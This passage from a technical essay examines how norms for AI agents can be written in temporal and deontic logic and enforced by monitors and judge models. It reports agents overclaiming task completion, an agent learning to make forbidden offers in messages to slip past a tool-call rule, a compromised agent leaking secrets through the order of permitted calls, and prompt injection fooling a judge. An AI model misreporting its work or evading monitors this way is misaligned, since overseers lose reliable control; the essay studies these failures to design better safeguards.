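Every run falls into exactly one class. The company's run is a violation because it contains D without C.

This reply is right about what temporal logic can express, and Governatori had already conceded the point. He writes that his example defeats one formalisation, not the logic itself. He still objects that a person must do all the legal reasoning before using the logic, by working out which norms apply and which runs break them.

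That objection has some force. The formulas in the table never mention permission, because Alechina and colleagues had worked out beforehand that permission to collect medical information comes down to having a court order. Suppose parliament adds the subject's consent as a second ground for collecting personal information. The act needs one new sentence and no edits to its section on medical information, but a developer has to find and change every C in the formulas. The developer could avoid this by defining a proposition *may_collect* and using it throughout, but then the formulas would contain a permission.

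Governatori notes that his paradox also arises in standard deontic logic. If a world with an excused violation counts as acceptable, and whatever happens in some acceptable world is permitted, then the violation itself is permitted.

### A proposition for the violation

The same method works for the assistant if the trace has a proposition for violations. In 1988, Meyer used this idea in a logic of actions, where an action is forbidden if performing it leads to a state marked V, for "violation". For the office, let *breach* be true at a step where the assistant tells Priya's colleagues about her health without her agreement, and let *apology* be true at a step where the assistant apologises to her. The monitor can store whether she has agreed, just as it can keep a count outside the formula.

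| Grade | Formula |
|---|---|
| Clean | G ¬breach |
| Repaired | F breach ∧ G(breach → X F apology) |
| Unrepaired | F(breach ∧ ¬X F apology) |

The X requires the apology to come after the breach, so a sentence of regret in the offending email does not count. A monitor for these grades needs three states: *clean*, *apology owed* and *repaired*. On the manager's morning, the monitor moves to *apology owed* at step 3 and is still there when the session ends. Before the final report, it could have reminded the assistant that it still owed an apology.

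Each grade is an ordinary trace property, but the formulas do not specify that *clean* is better than *repaired* and *repaired* better than *unrepaired*. A developer who gives a program only the three formulas has described three kinds of session without saying which one the program should aim for.

Penalties can supply the ranking. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) write norms in LTLf and train agents to minimise the penalties for violating them. Their case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations with a temporal element. Two years earlier, Neufeld and Ciabattoni, writing with Governatori, had maintained that LTL could not accommodate an obligation that depends on a violation. The newer work is good evidence that temporal formulas are enough in practice if something outside them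 represents how bad each violation is.

### What the agent can see to

O p means that p ought to be the case, but it doesn't specify who should bring it about. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) lists this among the difficulties of applying deontic logic to text, since "you must submit the report" specifies who is responsible and "taxes must be paid" does not. If an office rule is "Priya must receive an apology", the assistant and the manager may each leave the apology to the other.

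*Stit* logics, named for "sees to it that", add an operator for agency. The assistant sees to it that p when its choice guarantees p whatever anyone else does. The operator can express that something is none of the assistant's business. Let p mean that the team knows about Priya's illness. The assistant ought not to see to it that p, because telling people is up to Priya. For the same reason, it ought not to see to it that ¬p, for example by deleting her announcement. Standard deontic logic can only write these duties as O ¬p and O p, which conflict. With the stit operator, they become O ¬[stit p] and O ¬[stit ¬p], and an assistant that stays out of the matter meets both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stranger who has no business deciding whether your child is disciplined.

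These formulas still treat what an agent ought to do as a special case of what ought to be. John Horty rejected that in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*. Suppose the assistant has to update a backup on a drive that may fail during the write, and the manager values the results as follows:

| Choice | The drive works | The drive fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the old backup | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the old backup | 5 | 5 |
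| Write the new backup next to the old one | 10 | 5 |

On Horty's approach, one choice beats another if it does at least as well whatever happens outside the agent's control, and better in some case. An agent ought to see to it that p if every unbeaten choice guarantees p. Suppose the drive has no room for a second copy, so only the first two choices are available. Neither beats the other, because which one does better depends on whether the drive works, and the assistant cannot control that. It therefore has no duty to overwrite the old backup. It would have that duty if what ought to be were whatever holds in the best possible outcome, because in that outcome the assistant overwrites the backup and the drive works. If there is room for a second copy, the third choice beats the other two, and the assistant ought to make it.

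Probabilities can change what an agent is obliged to do. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses Expected Act Utilitarianism, a stit logic for agents in uncertain environments. If obligations follow expected value and the drive fails one time in ten, overwriting the old backup is worth 9 on average and keeping it is worth 5. If there is no room for a second copy, the assistant would then be obliged to overwrite the old backup.

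Obligations of this kind fail the system-dependence test for the same reason that the necessity of a deletion does. The assistant may overwrite the backup in exactly the same way whether or not there was room for a second copy, but under Horty's definition it has done wrong only if there was room.

### Preventing violations and responding to them

A *normative multi-agent system* is a group of software agents with norms that each agent can follow or break. Its designer can enforce a norm by making violations impossible or by detecting them and imposing sanctions.

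Agent-C prevents violations by blocking forbidden tool calls. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a newer system that takes its rules from a procedural manual, blocks calls that would break them, and advises the model on how to make progress with the task.

An agent that is prevented from violating a rule needs no contrary-to-duty obligations for it, because these apply only after a violation. But a program can only block violations it detects in time. Xiao and colleagues note that ContrAgent can hide a tool's result from the model but cannot undo what the tool has already done. ContrAgent also handles duties triggered by events. Given a rule of the form G(breach → X apologise), it would respond to a breach by telling the agent to call the apology tool next.

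Prevention can also be undesirable, for example when a doctor needs to open a patient's record at once. In such cases, sanctions help make the behaviour of independent agents more predictable, according to a handbook chapter also titled *Deontic Logic*. An office assistant, for instance, might lose its access to the mailbox. That protects the office, but it changes the assistant's behaviour only if the model takes such consequences into account.

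#### Roles and institutions

Norms also create the facts that other norms refer to. A *constitutive norm* states that one thing counts as another in a certain context, such as "a written yes from Priya counts as consent". A *regulative norm* tells agents what they must, may or must not do. Agents can violate only regulative norms. For example, a colleague who writes "yes" on Priya's behalf does not violate the norm about consent, but his message does not count as consent.

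The effect of a reply can likewise depend on the sender's role. If the manager's "yes" counts as approval and Omar's does not, the manager's can make a deletion permissible while Omar's leaves it forbidden. Norms can also reassign roles, for example by letting Omar approve deletions until Monday while the manager is on holiday. A temporal rule can use the proposition *approved* without any of this detail, but somebody has to keep its definition up to date.

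### A supervisor for Pac-Man

The most thorough tests of deontic reasoning in a learning agent use the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, eats pellets and avoids two ghosts. After the player eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and the player can eat them for 200 points each. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added a "vegan" norm that forbids the player from eating ghosts.

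Their *normative supervisor* sits between the game and a player that has already learned to maximise its score. At each step, it does the following:

1. It receives the positions in the maze and the list of possible moves.
2. It translates these facts and the norms into rules of a defeasible deontic logic.
3. A theorem prover works out which moves the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them.
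4. The player chooses the remaining move that it expects to score best.

If every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. It scores each move by the number of norms the move complies with minus the number it violates. This measure is crude because it penalizes breaking one important norm less than breaking two trivial ones.

In 100 games, a supervised player that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate none, while one that had learned to avoid all ghosts ate about three. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues then ran 1,000 games with each of several sets of norms. All the players in the table had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

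| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 (all orange) |
| Eat no ghosts, and avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, and avoid whole regions around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, but after one violation eat as many as you like | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.10 |

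Under the basic norm, the player scored fewer points but won almost as often. It still ate a few ghosts, almost always where two scared ghosts had trapped it. Adding a norm to keep it out of such traps removed the last violations, but banning whole regions made winning impossible because some of the food was there. A narrower ban still allowed a win, but the player often got stuck because it kept favoring the one move that the supervisor had removed.

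The last row shows a risk of norms that respond to violations. A first violation gave the player permission to eat more ghosts, and in 1,000 games it committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 under the plain rule. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra points after a violation affected what the player learned, leading it into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. They recommend not letting an agent collect rewards that result from a violation. An office could make the same mistake by allowing its assistant to discuss an illness freely after disclosing it.

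One response is to use the supervisor during training as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) uses the theorem prover to determine when to punish the learner, and reports that this works regardless of the size of the punishment. The agent then learns to take its norms into account when planning, whereas a filter only removes moves just before the agent acts.

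### Conflicting norms in language-model agents

Few systems for language-model agents use deontic logic directly. *Springdrift* (2026) describes one that comes close, which runs such agents over long periods. The system's operator gives every norm one of 14 levels, from aesthetic at the bottom to ethical at the top, and marks it as required, advisable or indifferent. The agent cannot change these settings.

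In a worked example, a user asks the agent to send an unreviewed report to a client without involving the operator. The request is a requirement at the professional level, but it conflicts with a legal requirement and with an ethical norm that is only advisable. Both outrank the request because a norm's level matters more than the strength of its wording, so the verdict is "prohibited".

A fixed ranking of norms settles conflicts that standard deontic logic cannot represent, and it leaves a record of which norm took priority and why. But it replaces weighing gains and harms with a decision the operator made in advance, so a very minor legal duty would always override an urgent professional one.

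*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) is more cautious about requirements that are ambiguous, subjective, in conflict or impossible to verify, and leaves them as advice to the agent. Its system, SpecHarness, lets an agent propose that it has met a requirement, but only an outside program can record this as fact, and only on admissible evidence. The caution seems justified, because across seven models, agents claimed to have finished 29 to 38 percentage points more often than they passed the official tests.

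"Don't embarrass a colleague" would therefore probably count as advice under SpecHarness, and deontic logic cannot turn it into an enforceable norm. The logic can represent what the assistant owes Priya after embarrassing her, whether her consent would have created an exception, and which norm prevails if the manager has ordered the assistant to explain her absence. But in each case, somebody still has to decide whether a particular email embarrasses her.

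Even the Pac-Man researchers found this difficult. Their player has no "eat a ghost" action, only four directions and "stop", so they wrote constitutive norms for when a move counts as eating. For example, moving north counts if a scared ghost is within reach to the north. But in the records of an early test, they found a case that these norms didn't cover. If the player and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move, so no norm forbids the move and the player eats the ghost. Norms for an office assistant are harder to write, because they have to cover every sentence it might write about Priya, while the maze has only 220 cells and two ghosts.

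## Can semantic propositions restore the trace property?

The office's disclosure norm became the ordinary temporal rule "agree before tell" once somebody supplied a proposition for whether an email mentions a colleague's health. A developer who would rather not learn epistemic, strategic or deontic logic may hope that every requirement works this way, and can argue as follows:

1. Every requirement sorts runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
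2. A developer can enrich the trace until it records whatever the verdict depends on.
3. A proposition such as *appropriate* can then label each step of the trace.
4. The requirement is therefore G appropriate, "always appropriate", which is a trace property.

The argument works for many requirements, but each of its three premises is false for some.

### Requirements that do not sort runs

Suppose the manager wants the assistant to treat employees alike. Priya and Omar each ask, in separate sessions, to move a meeting at a day's notice. The manager does not mind whether the assistant agrees or refuses, as long as it does the same for both.

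No set of acceptable runs can express equal treatment, however much each run records. An assistant that always agrees treats everyone equally, and so does one that always refuses. A set that expressed the requirement would therefore have to include every run in which an assistant agrees and every run in which one refuses. An assistant that agrees to Priya's request and refuses Omar's would then have only acceptable runs, even though it breaks the requirement.

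The defender can reply that a developer deploys one particular system. Fixing that system also fixes its other runs, so it either treats employees alike or does not. Let *fair* be true at every step if it does and false at every step otherwise. The rule is then G fair.

This is correct, but *fair* has the same value in every run of the system, so reading the trace gives a monitor no new information. As with *known_gone*, somebody has to find the value beforehand by comparing the runs, and repeat the comparison whenever the system changes.

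### Facts that never reach the log

Omar told nobody why he moved the review, and Priya might have given her consent in a corridor. If "trace" means any description of the run, however detailed, then the premise about enriching it is true, because a trace could include both of these facts and any other fact about the run. But a monitor can read only what some program or person has written down.

A monitor may be unable to determine even facts about software. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run shell commands. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, watches which files and network addresses the command uses, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. Watching a program from outside does not generally show which of the data it read ended up in the data it wrote. The monitor also cannot track in detail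 the activity inside databases and background programs.

Recording more can also conflict with other requirements. The office could log every conversation between Priya and her manager to check whether she had agreed to the email, but she would probably object to the logging more than to the email.

### Disputed labels and late labels

People can agree on everything in a trace and still label it differently. In *NOMOS*, 66.3% of an agent's changes to airline bookings broke the airline's policy on one reading of its clause about customer confirmation, and 36.8% did on a more permissive reading. The two readings define different trace properties, and the company has to choose between them because nothing in the log shows which is correct.

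Other labels depend on later events. If the assistant writes to a client that "Omar will call you tomorrow", nobody can yet say whether this is true. An auditor can label the message two days later, but a program that has to approve it now cannot. Splitting the proposition in two sometimes helps. In G(promise → F call), a monitor can evaluate *promise* when the assistant sends the message and *call* when Omar makes the call. The operator F, which means "eventually", allows for the time between them.

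"Always" can also be the wrong operator. If the label on each step depends only on what has happened so far, G appropriate can express only requirements for which every beginning of an acceptable trace is itself acceptable. "Apologise after a breach" is not one of them, because a trace that stops right after the breach is unacceptable, but the same trace followed by an apology is fine. For such requirements, the label belongs on the last step:

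F(acceptable ∧ ¬X true).

Since X true means that another step follows, ¬X true holds only at the end.

### When the proposition carries all the content

If all three premises hold, the last formula can express any trace property. No LTLf formula over tool names picks out the traces with an even number of steps, but F(even ∧ ¬X true) does if *even* is true at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. The logic is no stronger, because the program that evaluates *even* does the counting. Similarly, G appropriate is a correct formula for appropriateness, but whoever evaluates the proposition must decide what is appropriate.

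The defender can reasonably reply that every specification rests on propositions it does not analyse. "Approve before refund", for example, does not define a refund. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) expresses rules for agents in Datalog, a language of if-then statements. One rule blocks an action if it sends data outside the company, depends on untrusted input and contains something secret. The paper points out that the policy relies only on the declared meaning of these facts, not on how they were obtained. A developer can therefore improve the detector for secrets without changing the rule. Xiao and colleagues likewise note that once every atomic proposition has a value at each step, what remains is plain propositional LTLf.

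An unanalysed proposition is a problem only to the extent that it hides what people might disagree about. Suppose the manager and the developer disagree about the email to the team. With "agree before tell", they can find out whether they disagree about what the email said, whether Priya had consented, or whether consent should be necessary. With G appropriate, they can find out only that they disagree. A developer can test a formula by asking whether people who dispute the verdict would still agree on the value of each proposition. If they would, the way the formula combines the propositions helps determine the verdict.

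Even a well-divided formula can express the wrong requirement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, notes that enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what people intended, and calls checking this an open research problem.

### Sapien's narrow questions

*Sapien*, an October 2026 paper from researchers at Google, is the most direct attempt so far to put the reduction into practice. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that one task. The policy is a regular expression over tool calls, with conditions on their arguments. A program turns it into an automaton and blocks any call that the automaton does not permit.

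For the request "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", the policy lets the agent read the file and then send one email to Alice's address. A judge model, which sees only the notes and the email, also answers yes or no to whether the email faithfully summarises the notes. *Faithful* is therefore a semantic proposition, and ordinary code evaluates everything else. If a malicious sentence in the notes tricks the judge into answering yes, the agent can still do no more than send Alice one bad email.

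The researchers tested four models on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer office and programming tasks. They compared the policies with a simpler safeguard, a list of permitted tools for each task. The Toolathlon attack rates are for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the full benchmark.

| | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, compared with no policy | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 | Success rate within 4% |
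| Attacks ruled out by a list of permitted tools | 83–87% | 32% |
| Attacks ruled out by Sapien | 93–95% | 65% |
| Semantic attacks, as a share of those not ruled out | 82% | 84% |

The policies therefore reduce the number of completed tasks only slightly. Some of the failures come from reading a request too literally. In one task, a semantic check rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records stored it as a one-time payment.

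The attack figures rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and that the judge model answered "yes" to every question. They then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal, rather than counting how often an attack fooled a real agent. The policies therefore achieve the 93–95% with no contribution from their semantic propositions.

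This is a sensible way to measure a guarantee, since an attacker who can write text for the judge to read may deceive it. But it doesn't show how many semantic attacks the judge would have caught. It also inflates the last row of the table, where an attack carried by the wording of an email counts as successful whether or not a judge would have noticed it. On AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks aimed to make the agent output one particular sentence. A final reply involves no tool call, so the policy could not block these attacks.

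*Sapien* defines an ideal policy as one that admits every appropriate trajectory and no others, which accepts the premise that requirements sort runs into appropriate and inappropriate. According to the paper, there is generally no policy that admits only appropriate trajectories, because appropriateness can depend on meanings that resist exact specification. The difficulty is therefore in labeling each run correctly. If an infallible judge could answer "Is this appropriate?" for every run, its answers would define the ideal policy.

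The paper also mentions that a compromised agent can leak information through the order in which it makes permitted calls, a limit that no judge of single runs could remove. Suppose the policy lets the assistant read the calendar and the mailbox in either order. If the assistant reads the mailbox first whenever an employee is ill, anyone who can see the order of its calls learns who is ill, although every run satisfies the policy.

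### Checks without a model

*NOMOS*, by contrast, keeps language models out of the check. A model translates a company's written policy into rules once, before deployment. A program then approves or blocks each call using a fixed vocabulary of predicates, such as whether a ticket is in basic economy. The program determines the predicates' values from tool results and the user's messages, never from what the agent claims. In τ²-bench's airline domain, this cut the share of booking changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and in its retail domain from 30.8% to 6.9%.

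The drawback is that the system can enforce only what its vocabulary covers. It cannot enforce rules about what an agent may say, so it could not have stopped the email about chemotherapy.

Translating a policy into rules also requires interpretation, so removing the model from the check does not eliminate it. One telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model translating this policy wrote a rule that banned requesting payment *while* a bill was overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. Every proposition in the rule had a clear value, but the rule was the reverse of what the company wanted. The developers found the error by replaying the rule over old sessions, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had ended well. Such a replay cannot show in general that a predicate means what the clause means,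 and the paper does not claim that it can.

### Two per cent per message

Suppose an office relies on a judge model that reads every message and flags 2% of the faultless ones. If these errors are independent, the judge passes every message in a faultless run of 50 messages with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so it flags about 64% of the runs in which the assistant did nothing wrong.

| Faultless messages wrongly flagged | Runs of 10 messages flagged | Runs of 50 | Runs of 200 |
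|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The cause is the operator G, which requires the proposition to hold at every step, so a single wrong label makes the whole run fail. F requires the proposition to hold at least once, so a single wrong label can make a run pass when it should fail. If the rule is F apology and the judge, whether a model or a human, mistakes 2% of ordinary messages for apologies, it wrongly approves 64% of the 50-message runs that contain no apology.

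The figures are even worse when violations are rare. Suppose one run in 100 contains a single bad message and the judge catches 90% of bad messages. In 10,000 runs, it flags about 96 of the 100 bad ones, sometimes for the wrong message, and about 6,300 of the 9,900 good ones. Roughly 98 in every 100 flagged runs contain no violation, so reviewers will soon stop looking closely.

#### Errors that come together

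A judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the messages in one run share a topic, a writer and a style. This correlation means that fewer faultless runs are flagged, but each flagged run contains more errors. If the judge got either every message in a run wrong or none, the same 2% rate would flag just 2% of faultless runs, with all 50 messages wrong in each. Or suppose the judge misreads dry humour, which occurs in one office in ten, and wrongly flags 20% of the messages there and none elsewhere, which again averages 2%. Only about 10% of faultless runs would then contain a false flag, but these would include almost every run in the humorous office, making the assistant unusable there.

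It also weakens the obvious remedy, which is to ask several judges. If three judges each had a 2% error rate and erred independently, a majority of them would wrongly flag about 0.12% of messages and only 6% of faultless 50-message runs. But different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. He then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

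n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

Some of these "errors" occur on items that divided the 100 human annotators, which Kohli included deliberately. But the pattern also appears outside his test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. Elkoussy and Perez asked one judge five times for each verdict, which removes random variation but not a misunderstanding that recurs.

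Both panel studies compare different judges on the same items. The 64% depends on how one judge's errors cluster within a run, so a developer would have to measure that clustering on the agent's own traces.

### How reliable judges are on agent traces

Recent measurements of judges' agreement vary widely with the question the judges are asked. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone for a particular user, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 sessions (kappa 0.89), the best of these results. In *ParaAgent* (2026), one judge matched human labels on 83% of verdicts about whether an answer was faithful, and a smaller judge matched 76%. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) covers 3,808 records of tool use and reports only moderate agreement between judges, with a kappa of about 0.42 in the condition that included the correct trace.

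Even the best of these figures would be a problem over a long run. If a quarter of the judge's disagreements in *iPrefBench* (4.3% of cases) were false alarms, the judge would wrongly flag about 1% of what it checked. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 40% of faultless runs with 50 checks.

Judge models do better on narrow questions than on broad ones. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three of them with human annotators on 200 coding-agent sessions. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on specific points, such as the check on file reading, but less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking every action in a long log.

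Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found a similar division in a food-ordering agent that their company runs. The judge was better at spotting faults visible in one message, such as an invented statistic, than at spotting those that span several turns. In one conversation, a customer with dairy products in the basket mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order.

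The company's automatic quality gate caught none of 23 defects in one batch, but this is little evidence about the judge, because the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 later conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the basket or in how the agent handled confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice". The developers had given it no proposition for recording such faults, and the only other headings on its scoring sheet, intent and personalisation, did not fit them.

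These results are a practical reason to divide the work between formula and judge. Tracking what happened many steps ago is hard for judge models and trivial for an automaton. For the customer with the allergy, a developer could ask the judge only whether the current message mentions a dairy allergy, read the basket with ordinary code, and use the rule

¬F(allergy ∧ F(order ∧ dairy)),

which forbids placing an order that contains dairy once the customer has mentioned the allergy.

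Asking fewer questions also limits how far errors accumulate. Sapien's policies query the judge an average of 0.6 times per task on AgentDojo and about once on Toolathlon. With one question per run, a judge that wrongly answers no 2% of the time blocks 2% of faultless runs instead of 64%.

### Stricter and looser rules

Code could enforce 74% of the requirements that Hong and colleagues examined. For the rest, a developer who does not trust a judge can replace each requirement with a similar rule that code can check. A *stricter* rule accepts only traces that meet the requirement, so it lets no violation through, but it blocks some good work. A *looser* rule accepts every trace that meets the requirement, so it blocks no good work, but it misses some violations.

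Many substitutes are neither weaker nor stronger than the rule they replace. For the airline's rule against offering compensation without an explicit request, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation", and call this a weaker but more precise rule. It is more precise, but it can block compensation that the original rule allows and permit compensation that the original rule forbids.

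| What happens before the agent issues a voucher | The airline's policy | The exact-word rule |
|---|---|---|
| The customer only complains about the delay | Forbids it | Blocks it |
| The customer writes, "I want money for the night I spent at the airport" | Permits it | Blocks it |
| The agent writes, "Type 'compensation' if you would like some", and the customer does | Forbids it | Permits it |

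In the last row, the agent makes the kind of offer that the policy forbids. It can do this because the rule restricts its tool calls but not its messages. An agent that the rule repeatedly blocks has a reason to learn to make such offers in messages.

A truly stricter rule would remove the compensation tool and let the agent write about money only in fixed templates, so an employee would have to handle every claim. A looser rule would block the tool until the customer had sent a first message, which would prevent little more than the agent opening the conversation with a voucher.

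Strict predicates can block legitimate work as well as attacks. For AgentDojo's tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, *NOMOS* replaced one predicate with a broader one that blocks any recipient or target the user has not named. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of the tasks required the agent to act on something it had discovered by reading, which the rule prevented.

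The monitor of Sistla and colleagues is strict in a less disruptive way. If a program reads one file and later writes another, the monitor assumes that data passed between them, even when none did. On two benchmarks of coding agents, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless sessions. Its scope excludes purely semantic attacks, which Sistla and colleagues say no formal guardrail can prevent without sacrificing usefulness.

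A loose rule can permit payments the user didn't intend. The *NOMOS* rule for AgentDojo's banking tasks permits payments to anyone whom the user has named or paid before. It stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the money to a previous payee, which the rule allowed. It also refused a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

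It often makes sense to use one rule of each kind and leave the cases between them to a judge model. The airline could automatically issue compensation when the customer has chosen "claim compensation" from a menu and refuse it before the customer has written anything, then ask the judge about the rest. If two such rules settled 45 of the 50 messages in a run, a judge with a 2% error rate would flag about 10% of faultless runs instead of 64%.

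Substitution can even help with requirements that compare runs. A manager who wants equal treatment can tell the assistant to accept every request to move a meeting at a day's notice. This is a trace property, and an assistant that satisfies it treats all such requests alike. But the manager gives up the option of refusing everyone, which would have been just as fair.

Secrecy is harder to guarantee this way. "Never give a reason for an absence" is also a trace property, and it would have kept Priya's illness out of the email. But the team could still guess that she was ill unless healthy employees are sometimes absent too, and a monitor cannot determine that from the trace it is checking.
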